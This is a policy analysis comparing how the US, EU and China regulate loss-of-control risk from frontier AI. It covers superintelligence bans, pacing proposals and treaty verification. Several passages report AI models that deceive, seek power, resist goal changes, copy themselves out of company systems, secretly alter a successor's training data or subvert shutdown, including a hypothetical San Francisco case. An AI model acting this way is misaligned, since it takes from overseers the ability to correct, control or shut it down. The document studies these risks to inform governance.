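The EU's AI Act is a binding law that applies to any company offering a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. Its strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The law presumes a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations, a tenth of California's threshold. The hypothetical cluster of a hundred thousand chips would pass the EU threshold in about three days. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer may argue that its model doesn't pose systemic risk, and the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk if it is just as capable.

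Under Article 55, the developer must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must assess and reduce systemic risks. The developer must also report serious incidents without undue delay and protect the model from theft. These duties have applied since August 2025, but developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market then.

The Act mentions loss of control in Recital 110, which repeats the Bletchley declaration's wording on control and alignment and adds the risk of models copying themselves or training other models. Recitals are introductory text that helps courts interpret a law, but they do not create duties of their own. Much of the practical detail comes from the Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025.

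The Code requires every signatory to assess four risks, which are loss of control, weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. It defines loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The possible sources it lists include models that deceive people, seek power or resist changes to their goals, and AI that creates or improves other AI. These concerns make up much of the argument that AI could cause human extinction, but the Code does not draw that conclusion.

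Each signatory must decide in advance how much risk is acceptable and must not go ahead with a model that exceeds the limit. The Code also sets deadlines for reporting incidents. If a model copies itself out of the company's systems, for example, the company must make its first report within five days, even if no one was hurt. California's main incident category does not cover near misses of this kind.

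Signing the Code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed all of it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. A company that does not sign must still obey the Act and show by other means that it complies. The Code's main weakness is that each company chooses its own limit on risk. A developer that considered a 5% chance of catastrophe acceptable would have to defend that figure to the Commission's AI Office, but the Code sets no maximum acceptable risk for the Office to enforce.

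The AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself or have outside experts test it, and fine a company up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of $50 billion could be fined up to $1.5 billion, 1,500 times California's maximum for one violation. Under Article 93, the Commission can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. These powers have been in force for only four months, so it is too early to judge how readily the Commission will use them against a large American company.

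The best-known delays concern other parts of the Act. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules for "high-risk" uses, such as software that sorts job applicants, by up to 16 months. Under the proposal, the Commission's powers over general-purpose models would still start in August 2026.

### Models that never leave the laboratory

The AI Act's duties depend on a company putting a model on the European market, and it is unclear whether they apply when the company only uses the model itself. Recital 97 exempts models used for purely internal processes, provided that these processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. It also states that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties, but then excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

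A model that only designs its successor seems to fit that last exclusion. If a laboratory in California built such a model, used it to develop a better one, and offered only the better one in Europe, the AI Office could examine the second model and ask how the laboratory made it. The office would struggle to claim authority over the first model, even though its faults could have spread to all the later ones.

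The Commission's guidelines narrow the gap by treating a model's life as starting with its main training run, so a developer that intends to sell a model should assess its risks long before launch. They can do little about a model that nobody plans to sell. A company like Safe Superintelligence might therefore stay outside the Act until it was ready to release a superintelligence. With no revenue before then, it would also fall below the revenue threshold in California's law.

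### Chinese rules and Chinese warnings

In September 2024 a Chinese standards committee published the AI Safety Governance Framework, with the support of the country's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. The framework warned that AI might one day gather resources by itself, copy itself, seek power and try "to seize control from humans". A second version in September 2025 made preventing loss of control one of its principles and linked such a loss to threats to humanity's survival. It is more direct about this than the White House accord or anything British ministers told the House of Lords in January 2026.

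Companies do not have to follow the framework, however. China's binding rules have other purposes. Since August 2023, any company offering the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion has had to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. The technical standard for the assessment lists 31 risks, most of which concern forbidden political content, discrimination, unfair business practices or violations of people's rights. The list does not include the risk that people might lose control of the model.

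Since September 2025, China has also required companies to label AI-generated text, images, sound and video, visibly and in the file's metadata. The labels help people recognise fake videos but would not restrain a superintelligence. China's revised Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, requires the state to monitor AI risks and strengthen supervision, but sets no specific duties on loss of control.

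China's registration rules have the same gap as Europe's. They do not apply to organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China. A company would not need to register an internal model, even one that trained its own successor, until it offered that model to the public.

On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, published by AsiaOne that month, reports that companies would need a licence to deploy restricted models overseas, but not to serve foreign users through websites or apps. Technology already published would be exempt, and new open-source exports would get simpler licensing. The commerce ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse. The controls could slow the spread of a dangerous model,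 but they would not stop a company from training one in China.

### How seriously China takes extinction

Outsiders disagree about whether the warnings in Chinese documents reflect real concern. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Communist Party's leadership that AI brought risks never seen before, and called for early-warning and emergency-response systems. Leading Chinese computer scientists, including the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao, have signed international statements about catastrophic risk. Researchers at Fudan University have tested whether AI systems can copy themselves. The party, which has never shared power, also has an obvious reason to worry about a machine that might take it.

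The assessments that China requires of AI companies do not test for loss of control, as they presumably would if officials considered it a top priority. The government is also pressing industries to adopt AI quickly, and Chinese developers publish many powerful models that anyone can download.

When Chinese officials call for "controllable" technology, they often mean technology that does not depend on foreign suppliers, or that the party can supervise. A call for AI to remain controllable may therefore have nothing to do with AI escaping human control. The framework's references to AI copying itself and seizing control are much less ambiguous, so at least some of the people who write Chinese policy clearly have this danger in mind. There is little public evidence that they have persuaded those who write the binding rules.

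Published rules also don't cover everything the Chinese government can do. The Cyberspace Administration can suspend an AI service for serious violations, and the party has informal ways to stop almost any company. In November 2020 regulators halted the payments company Ant Group's share sale, which was set to be the largest in history, two days before trading was due to begin. A government that can do that could probably shut down a training run in a day, but nobody outside it knows what evidence would make it do so.

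### The five tests

The table applies to all three governments the tests that Britain mostly failed.

| Test | United States | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the government know what developers are building? | Partly: voluntary federal access, and quarterly reports to California on internal use | Partly: compulsory notification, but doubtful for models that stay internal | Partly: registration of public services only |
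| Can it compel disclosure? | Partly: state laws with small penalties | Yes, for models on the EU market | Partly: mostly about content |
| Can it stop a dangerous project? | No specific power | Partly: it can remove a model from its market but not halt training abroad | Probably, through informal power |
| Will it act before the danger arrives? | No | Partly: the powers are in force, but the Commission has set no trigger of its own | Unknown: no published trigger |
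| Does its reach cover the developers that matter? | Partly: most Western developers, but not Chinese ones | Partly: only those that want European customers | Partly: Chinese developers only |

Most independent comparisons don't measure how well governments are dealing with the risk of extinction. Levi and colleagues describe the American approach as "comparatively light-touch" beside the EU's binding duties, and consider Britain's testing of models more institutionalised than America's. They compare legal obligations, so their work doesn't establish which country is safer. The International Monetary Fund's AI Preparedness Index ranked Singapore first in 2023, but it scores countries on digital infrastructure, skills, innovation and the general quality of their regulation. A country's score would hardly change if it gained the power to halt a dangerous training run. The Future of Life Institute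 grades companies instead of governments, and they are largely the companies that the US government is asking to regulate themselves. In 2025 it gave none of them more than a D for existential safety.

### Why the results differ

Suppose a company in San Francisco discovers that its best internal model has been secretly altering the data used to train the next one. Under SB 53, the company might have to tell California within 15 days, if its lawyers agreed that the deception had materially increased catastrophic risk. State and federal officials could ask the company to stop, but no AI law would let them force it to. The EU's AI Office might have no authority over the company until it offered a model in Europe. If the same thing happened in Beijing, officials might not find out, since no rule clearly requires a report, but once they did, they could end the project the same day.

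The United States has more unused power over AI development than any other country. Its laws could cover the laboratories, data centres and staff of nearly every leading Western developer, as well as models that never go on sale. The administration has chosen not to use them that way. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president praised the policy of working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the United Nations Security Council in September that governments should avoid creating new international structures that could hold back innovation. But American rules cannot reach Chinese laboratories without international agreements, and fear of those laboratories is one of the main arguments against regulating AI in the United States.

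The EU has the opposite problem, because it has written detailed law for an industry based mostly elsewhere. Its strongest leverage is access to its market of about 450 million people. Companies that want to sell there have good reason to test their chatbots properly, and people outside the EU get some of the benefit, since a developer will not usually run two safety programmes for one model. But a laboratory that believed it was months away from superintelligence might delay European sales rather than comply with EU law.

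China's government can act without a new law or a company's consent, which is an advantage in an emergency. It could use the same power to order a company to speed up, and Chinese courts and newspapers probably wouldn't object. Other governments can't see whether China has restrained a project, which makes it harder for them to justify restraining their own.

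## Would a ban, a pause or an international agreement do better?

An agreement that bound both the United States and China, with inspections to catch cheating, would do more than any current policy to stop a company from building superintelligence too soon, but it is also the furthest from happening. A British ban could stop dangerous work in Britain, but not in California or Beijing. The slowdown that Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed in November 2026 would directly affect work inside the laboratories, but available estimates suggest it would delay superintelligence by only a few months.

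### A ban until scientists agree

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can do it safely and controllably, and the public strongly supports it. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed it. They had also signed the one-sentence statement of 2023, which called only for treating extinction risk from AI as a global priority. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed the 2023 statement but not the 2025 one.

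Lord Browne of Ladyton, a former defence secretary, joined them and more than 800 other prominent people. He argues for a ban in *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, published by RUSI, a British defence research institute. He says nobody has a technical way in sight to control AI more intelligent than people, so no state has an interest in anyone building it, and every government could in principle accept a prohibition. He wants Britain to ban development at home and then gather a coalition of states to ban it everywhere.

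His conclusion follows only for governments that accept his premise. A government that expects to control superintelligence has a strong interest in getting it first. The statement also leaves open who would decide whether scientists broadly agree. Hinton and Yann LeCun have disagreed about the danger for years, so a ban with that condition might last for decades. Supporters can fairly reply that the ban should stay while experts still disagree about whether superintelligence will kill everyone.

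Polls suggest that the idea is popular. In a survey of 2,000 American adults that the Future of Life Institute published with the statement, 64% said that companies should not build superhuman AI until it is shown to be safe, or should never build it. Only 5% wanted development to continue as fast as possible. In January 2025, YouGov found that 60% of British adults favoured outlawing AI smarter than humans. ControlAI, which campaigns for such a law, paid for the British poll. Answers about unfamiliar technology also depend heavily on how the questions are worded, and neither result shows how many people would still support a ban if it delayed a cancer drug or if China ignored it.

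### What Alex Sobel's bill would prohibit

Within weeks of each other, legislators in London and Washington introduced bills to ban superintelligence. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) links this campaign to fears of AI escaping human control. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced the British bill on 8 September 2026. ControlAI drafted it with Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer. ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* gives three aims: to prohibit the development of superintelligence in Britain, to monitor and restrict its precursors, and to start Britain on leading negotiations for an international agreement. The bill would create new criminal offences, punishable by large fines or prison, and oblige the government to seek a global ban, according to Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*.

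ControlAI's draft *UK ASI Security Bill* defines superintelligence by what it could do to the state, whereas most definitions compare AI with people. The bill covers any AI system that can seriously damage Britain's security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police.

This definition avoids a long argument about what intelligence is. A system that outperformed every physicist but could not threaten the state would remain legal. The definition also depends only on what a system can do, so a company could not defend itself by claiming that its superintelligence was friendly.

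It is hard to tell when a system meets the definition. Nobody can safely test whether an AI could defeat an army, and by the time it was obvious that one could, it would be too late to prosecute anyone. The definition may also cover systems far short of superintelligence. OpenAI's latest models broke into a hardened test network in every completed run, and a prosecutor could argue that a model able to cripple police computers already makes the police "ineffective".

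The bill partly deals with this by also covering "precursor resources", such as computing power, which must be measurable by quantity, capacity or throughput. Measurable limits are easier to enforce, just as speeding is easier to prove than dangerous driving. Inspectors could enforce a limit on chips long before anyone could prove that a superintelligence existed, so that limit would probably matter more than the definition.

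Sobel and ControlAI have also proposed a more modest measure. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* would amend the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to let a minister order British data centres to shut down as a last resort in an AI emergency. More than ten MPs from several parties support it. The power would fill part of the gap left by the Civil Contingencies Act without forbidding any research in advance. But it would do nothing about an AI that had already copied itself abroad, and shutting down a data centre could cut off the hospitals and banks that use it.

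### The government's refusal

On 11 September more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to Andy Burnham asking him to back Sobel's bill and use Britain's G20 presidency to pursue a treaty. Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reports that the signatories included 15 former ministers, a former head of the civil service, Labour's John McDonnell and the former Conservative minister Zac Goldsmith. They wanted Britain to build "a coalition of the willing". The government answered that the bill was not the right approach.

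That will probably keep the bill from passing. Sobel introduced it under the Ten Minute Rule, which gives MPs outside the government a few minutes to argue for a bill, and such bills very rarely become law without the government's help. The Commons scheduled the bill's first full debate for 13 November. Sobel wrote that his bill would at least compel ministers to reckon with the threat. He counted over 125 parliamentarians who supported ControlAI's broader call for binding rules on the most powerful AI.

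Since then Burnham has told other nations that people must always keep control of AI. That principle rules out an AI able to defeat the army, the government and the police, so he and Sobel now seem to agree about the aim. They differ over whether Britain should legislate before others do. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government will seek common international safeguards before it introduces a dedicated AI law. An international agreement would still need domestic laws to bind companies, so preparing a British law now would not be wasted effort.

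### The American bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September, according to ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026). In a statement from Sanders's office, Casar said the most advanced AI faces less regulation "than the average food truck". The bill goes further than Sobel's. Besides banning superintelligence, it would pause all advanced AI development until a new federal department had written rules and was ready to review models. People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty".

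Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence in two ways. The first definition covers AI that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, and resembles ControlAI's. The second covers any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Today's frontier models arguably meet the second definition, since they write most of their makers' code and produce original mathematics. The bill might therefore ban products that over a billion people already use, although nobody would call them superintelligent in Good's sense. The breadth of the second definition supports Gizmodo's criticism that superintelligence is "a nebulous term".

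The new department would also monitor frontier AI for dangerous capabilities and supervise their removal. The summary's examples are subverting shutdown commands and carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks. These are better legal tests than general intelligence because an inspector can look for them, as AISI did when it found GPT-6 Astra attacking simulated targets. Removing these capabilities is harder than detecting them, because training can suppress a behaviour without removing its cause.

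Republican leaders oppose a moratorium. On television in September, House Speaker Mike Johnson rejected one, warning about China and saying that the companies were responsible for making AI safe (Saunders 2026, *AIPolitics 29*).

### Slowing down instead

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace" the automation of AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The signatories include OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Amodei (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*).

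By September, Amodei was arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies had to start improving their models more slowly so that work on preventing the risks could keep up. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that progress "should be slower than it otherwise could be" but said this did not mean stopping. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposed a coordinated slowdown (ABC News, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*, 2026).

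*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) outlines a law that would require companies to assess the risks each time they started training a frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and independent evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly an employee's access. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use. The law would so cover models that are never released, which European law may not cover and British law does not.

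Its most original part is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. A company that trained a significantly more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models, and a regulator could lengthen the wait. If a model finished training on 1 March, the company could test and sell it, but until May researchers working on its successor would have to use the previous model. The delay would give people time to look for hidden faults in the new model before it could pass them on to its successor.

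On the same day, OpenAI co-founders Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a different limit, a shared cap on how far AI may surpass people. Companies would have to prove their safeguards before each step up. Altman and Brockman warned that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it was far beyond human understanding, according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026).

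### How much time the wait would buy

Two analyses have estimated the effect of waiting. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives results for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model, so the agreement between the two analyses is weak evidence that they are right.

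| Measure | What it would delay | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| 60 to 90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| Six-week delay to one model's pretraining, its first and largest stage of training | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |

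The total delay can be longer than a single wait because the company has to wait again with each new AI. If six more generations came before superintelligence and all work stopped during each 60-day wait, the delay would be 360 days. The modelled delay is only about a third of that because researchers keep working with the previous AI, which is almost as good.

Lifland also generously assumes that the rule applies to every small improvement. Amodei's wording covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company might avoid the wait by improving its models in many small steps.

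So far Anthropic has committed to the 14-day version, as an experiment, and has delayed its next pretraining run by six weeks. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares this to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. The criticism is harsh but largely fair, since Amodei himself argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and his proposed wait would add much less time.

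By a simple count of lives based on Bostrom's argument, a 126-day delay would still be worthwhile if it cut the chance of extinction by more than 0.26 percentage points. The delay might achieve that if testers used the time well and the company acted on what they found.

Lifland would rather pause AI research as soon as possible, negotiate with China, and resume slowly only if China seemed determined to race. He thinks making the risk very small will take many years, far longer than America's lead over China. Amodei calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable" because he believes that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that people can build AI safely. Lifland's argument about time is stronger, because Amodei gives no reason to expect that a slowdown within one country's lead would be enough. But a pause in America alone would use up that lead while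 China decided whether to negotiate.

### David Sacks's criticism

David Sacks's charge of "regulatory capture" is partly about small models. VandeHei and Allen report that he thinks rules with high fixed costs would not work for the many small models that businesses customise for themselves. In October he attacked a draft bill that he said Anthropic had written. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), the bill defined frontier models as those trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations, and he thought this threshold would eventually cover much of Silicon Valley.

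He is right about the threshold. A thousand chips, each doing 400 trillion calculations a second, would need about 290 days to reach it. Once chips were ten times faster, a start-up with a thousand of them could reach it in a month. Congress could let a regulator raise the threshold so that it covered only the leading models. But a rising threshold would miss dangerous models if developers learned to build them with less computing power, so the regulator would also have to monitor what models can do.

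Sacks's broader objection is that the companies don't need a law. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks told them to go ahead and agree not to build superintelligence. He told them not to ask for a suspension of competition law "so you can form a cartel", or for an approval system that would replace product liability. He also said the fears were "becoming a panic" (CBS News, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*).

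An agreement between two companies would not bind Meta, whose chief executive opposes such an agreement, or any Chinese developer. The two companies also have some reason to worry about competition law, which generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. Product liability is useful against ordinary harm, but it cannot compensate anyone for extinction. From 9 December 2026, European rules will apply strict product liability to standalone software, so victims will not have to prove negligence.

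### From Bletchley to Manchester

International meetings on AI have so far produced declarations and voluntary promises. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to define the level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. The next summit, in Paris in February 2025, focused more on investment, and Britain and the United States refused to sign its declaration. The Delhi summit a year later was mainly about spreading AI's benefits. In August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly created a panel of 40 scientific experts, which can inform governments about research but has no power to inspect laboratories or order anyone to stop their work.

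Burnham hopes to reach a global AI deal through the G20. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* that in September he presented Britain as an honest broker. His proposed "Manchester Compact" would be based on the four principles he gave MPs. The Prime Minister's Office says AISI will publish details of new international standards before G20 leaders meet in Miami in mid-December, and that Britain will make the institute's expertise available to other countries. Britain holds the G20 presidency in 2027 and aims to have members sign the compact at a summit that November.

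The G20 includes the United States, China and the European Union, so an agreement there could cover nearly every frontier developer. But it works by consensus, and its declarations are not legally binding. Its members' latest text on AI, from September, is G20's *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026), which opens with productivity, competitiveness and economic growth. That month, Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, according to ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

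Some signs are more encouraging. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed Burnham's call. Amodei notes that the White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents. A hotline would let one government warn the other about an escaped AI, and it could be a starting point for further negotiations, though it would not limit what either country builds.

The timetable is a serious weakness. If the length of tasks AI can complete keeps growing at the rate METR measured, it will increase about tenfold before the planned signing. A compact of principles would also leave each government to decide whether its own companies complied. To change what those companies do, the compact would need limits that other countries could check.

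### How inspectors could check a treaty

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by researchers at MIRI, is the most detailed published draft of such an agreement. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would postpone superintelligence, potentially for decades. Members would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> calculations and monitor those above 10<sup>22</sup>. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips would have to keep it in a registered facility.

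At 400 trillion calculations a second each, 16 chips would take about five years to perform 10<sup>24</sup> calculations, so a small hidden cluster would not be much use. A data centre with 100,000 chips could do it in about seven hours, so an annual visit there would be pointless and inspectors would need almost continuous monitoring.

| Method | What it could reveal | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
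| Counting chips from factory to data centre | A country that has more chips than it declares | Chips sold before counting began, smuggled chips and secret factories |
| Inspecting data centres | Undeclared training on declared chips | Sites that inspectors do not know about |
| Measuring power use and heat | Large undeclared data centres | Small clusters, or data centres inside other heavy industry |

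The most advanced chips are unusually easy to count because few factories can make them. Most of those factories are in Taiwan and depend on machines from a single Dutch company, ASML. Taiwan does not belong to the G20, so the Manchester Compact would need its cooperation separately. China also makes some AI chips, and inspectors would need access to its chip factories.

Inspectors must then find out what the chips are doing. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit, a computer scientist, proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training. The developer would give inspectors a record of the whole training run, and the inspectors would repeat small parts of it to see whether they got the same snapshots. A false record would be hard to produce. But companies and armed forces would resist handing over such secret records, so inspectors might have to work on sealed computers that both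 sides trusted.

Power use provides an independent check. With cooling and other equipment, an H100 needs roughly 1.4 kilowatts, so 100,000 would need about 140 megawatts. Grid operators would notice that, and satellites could detect the heat. But sixteen H100s need only about 22 kilowatts, which is easy to hide in an ordinary office building.

### Cheating and cheaper training

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then built an enormous secret germ-weapons programme, which the convention had no inspectors to detect. An AI treaty without inspections would invite similar cheating, and each side's suspicion of the other might be enough to restart the race to build superintelligent AI.

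Inspections could be imperfect as long as they found any secret project before it reached superintelligence, which is easier if the project has to use far fewer chips to stay hidden. The need for many chips also weakens the concern that North Korea or a terrorist group would build superintelligence while everyone else held back, since neither could easily acquire and power a giant data centre. A project that began with a stolen advanced model would start much further ahead, so a treaty would also have to make companies protect their existing models.

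Limits on computing power will weaken as training becomes more efficient. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given level of ability was halving about every eight months. At that rate, a model that takes 10<sup>26</sup> calculations to train today would take 10<sup>24</sup> about four and a half years from now. MIRI's researchers would therefore ban some research into more efficient methods too, and they accept that new methods could undermine the agreement they propose.

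This is the hardest part of their proposal to enforce, because inspectors can count chips but can't detect a researcher working out a better algorithm on paper. Banning such research would also make some ordinary computer science illegal. A treaty based on computing power is better seen as a delay of several years than as a permanent solution, and its value depends on what researchers learn about controlling AI in the meantime.

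### Lost benefits and concentrated power

The draft treaty would let people keep using existing AI, and applying it better could bring much of the medical and economic benefit. But a halt lasting decades would forgo far more benefits than Amodei's wait. Bostrom's argument suggests that, at most, each year of delay would lead to the deaths of 0.75% of the world's population who would otherwise have lived. At that rate, a halt that removed a 10% extinction risk entirely would be worthwhile for about 13 years. The less likely superintelligence is to abolish death, the longer a halt could be worthwhile.

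A treaty could also concentrate power. The governments running it would decide who could use large amounts of computing power, and they might exempt their own armed forces. An exemption would leave the extinction risk in place, because dangerous work could continue in secret laboratories. The limits would therefore have to cover military projects, where governments are least willing to admit inspectors. An unrestricted race could also concentrate power, since whoever won it and kept control of the AI would have more power than any inspectorate.

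### Nuclear weapons, clones and embryos

Browne's comparison with nuclear weapons supports the idea that enemies can agree to limit a technology they both fear. Under a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed more than 2,600 missiles and inspected each other's bases. International inspectors also check civilian nuclear sites in most of the world, and only nine states have nuclear weapons.

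The comparison with nuclear treaties fails in several ways. Those treaties mostly let the leading powers keep their weapons, whereas a ban on superintelligence would have to stop those powers first. Governments negotiated the treaties after seeing Hiroshima, but a disaster caused by superintelligence might leave no survivors to learn from it. Enriched uranium has few uses, while hospitals, banks and film studios all use AI chips. A thief could also copy a stolen AI model, which isn't possible with a stolen bomb. Nuclear treaties have sometimes failed too, notably with North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

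Human cloning is a more encouraging case, but the temptation was weaker than it is with AI. Scientists announced the birth of Dolly the cloned sheep in 1997, Britain banned reproductive cloning of people in 2001, and nobody is known to have cloned a person since, even without a worldwide binding treaty. Cloning a person offers little profit and no military advantage, so governments did not have to restrain anyone who badly wanted to do it. AI companies have investors, customers and governments urging them on. Restraint failed even in biology when the temptation was stronger. In 2018 a Chinese scientist, He Jiankui, announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls, against the consensus of his profession.

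Mary Warnock's committee on embryo research is the best model for a British law on AI. Its 14-day limit on growing embryos became part of an Act of 1990, backed by a regulator that licenses laboratories and by criminal penalties. The limit succeeded partly because it was clear. A cap on computing power would be similarly clear, but it measures danger less directly and needs regular revision. Embryo research was also easier to regulate than AI. Britain could act without much regard for other countries, since an embryo in a foreign laboratory threatened nobody in Britain, and Parliament could take six years to turn Warnock's report into law.
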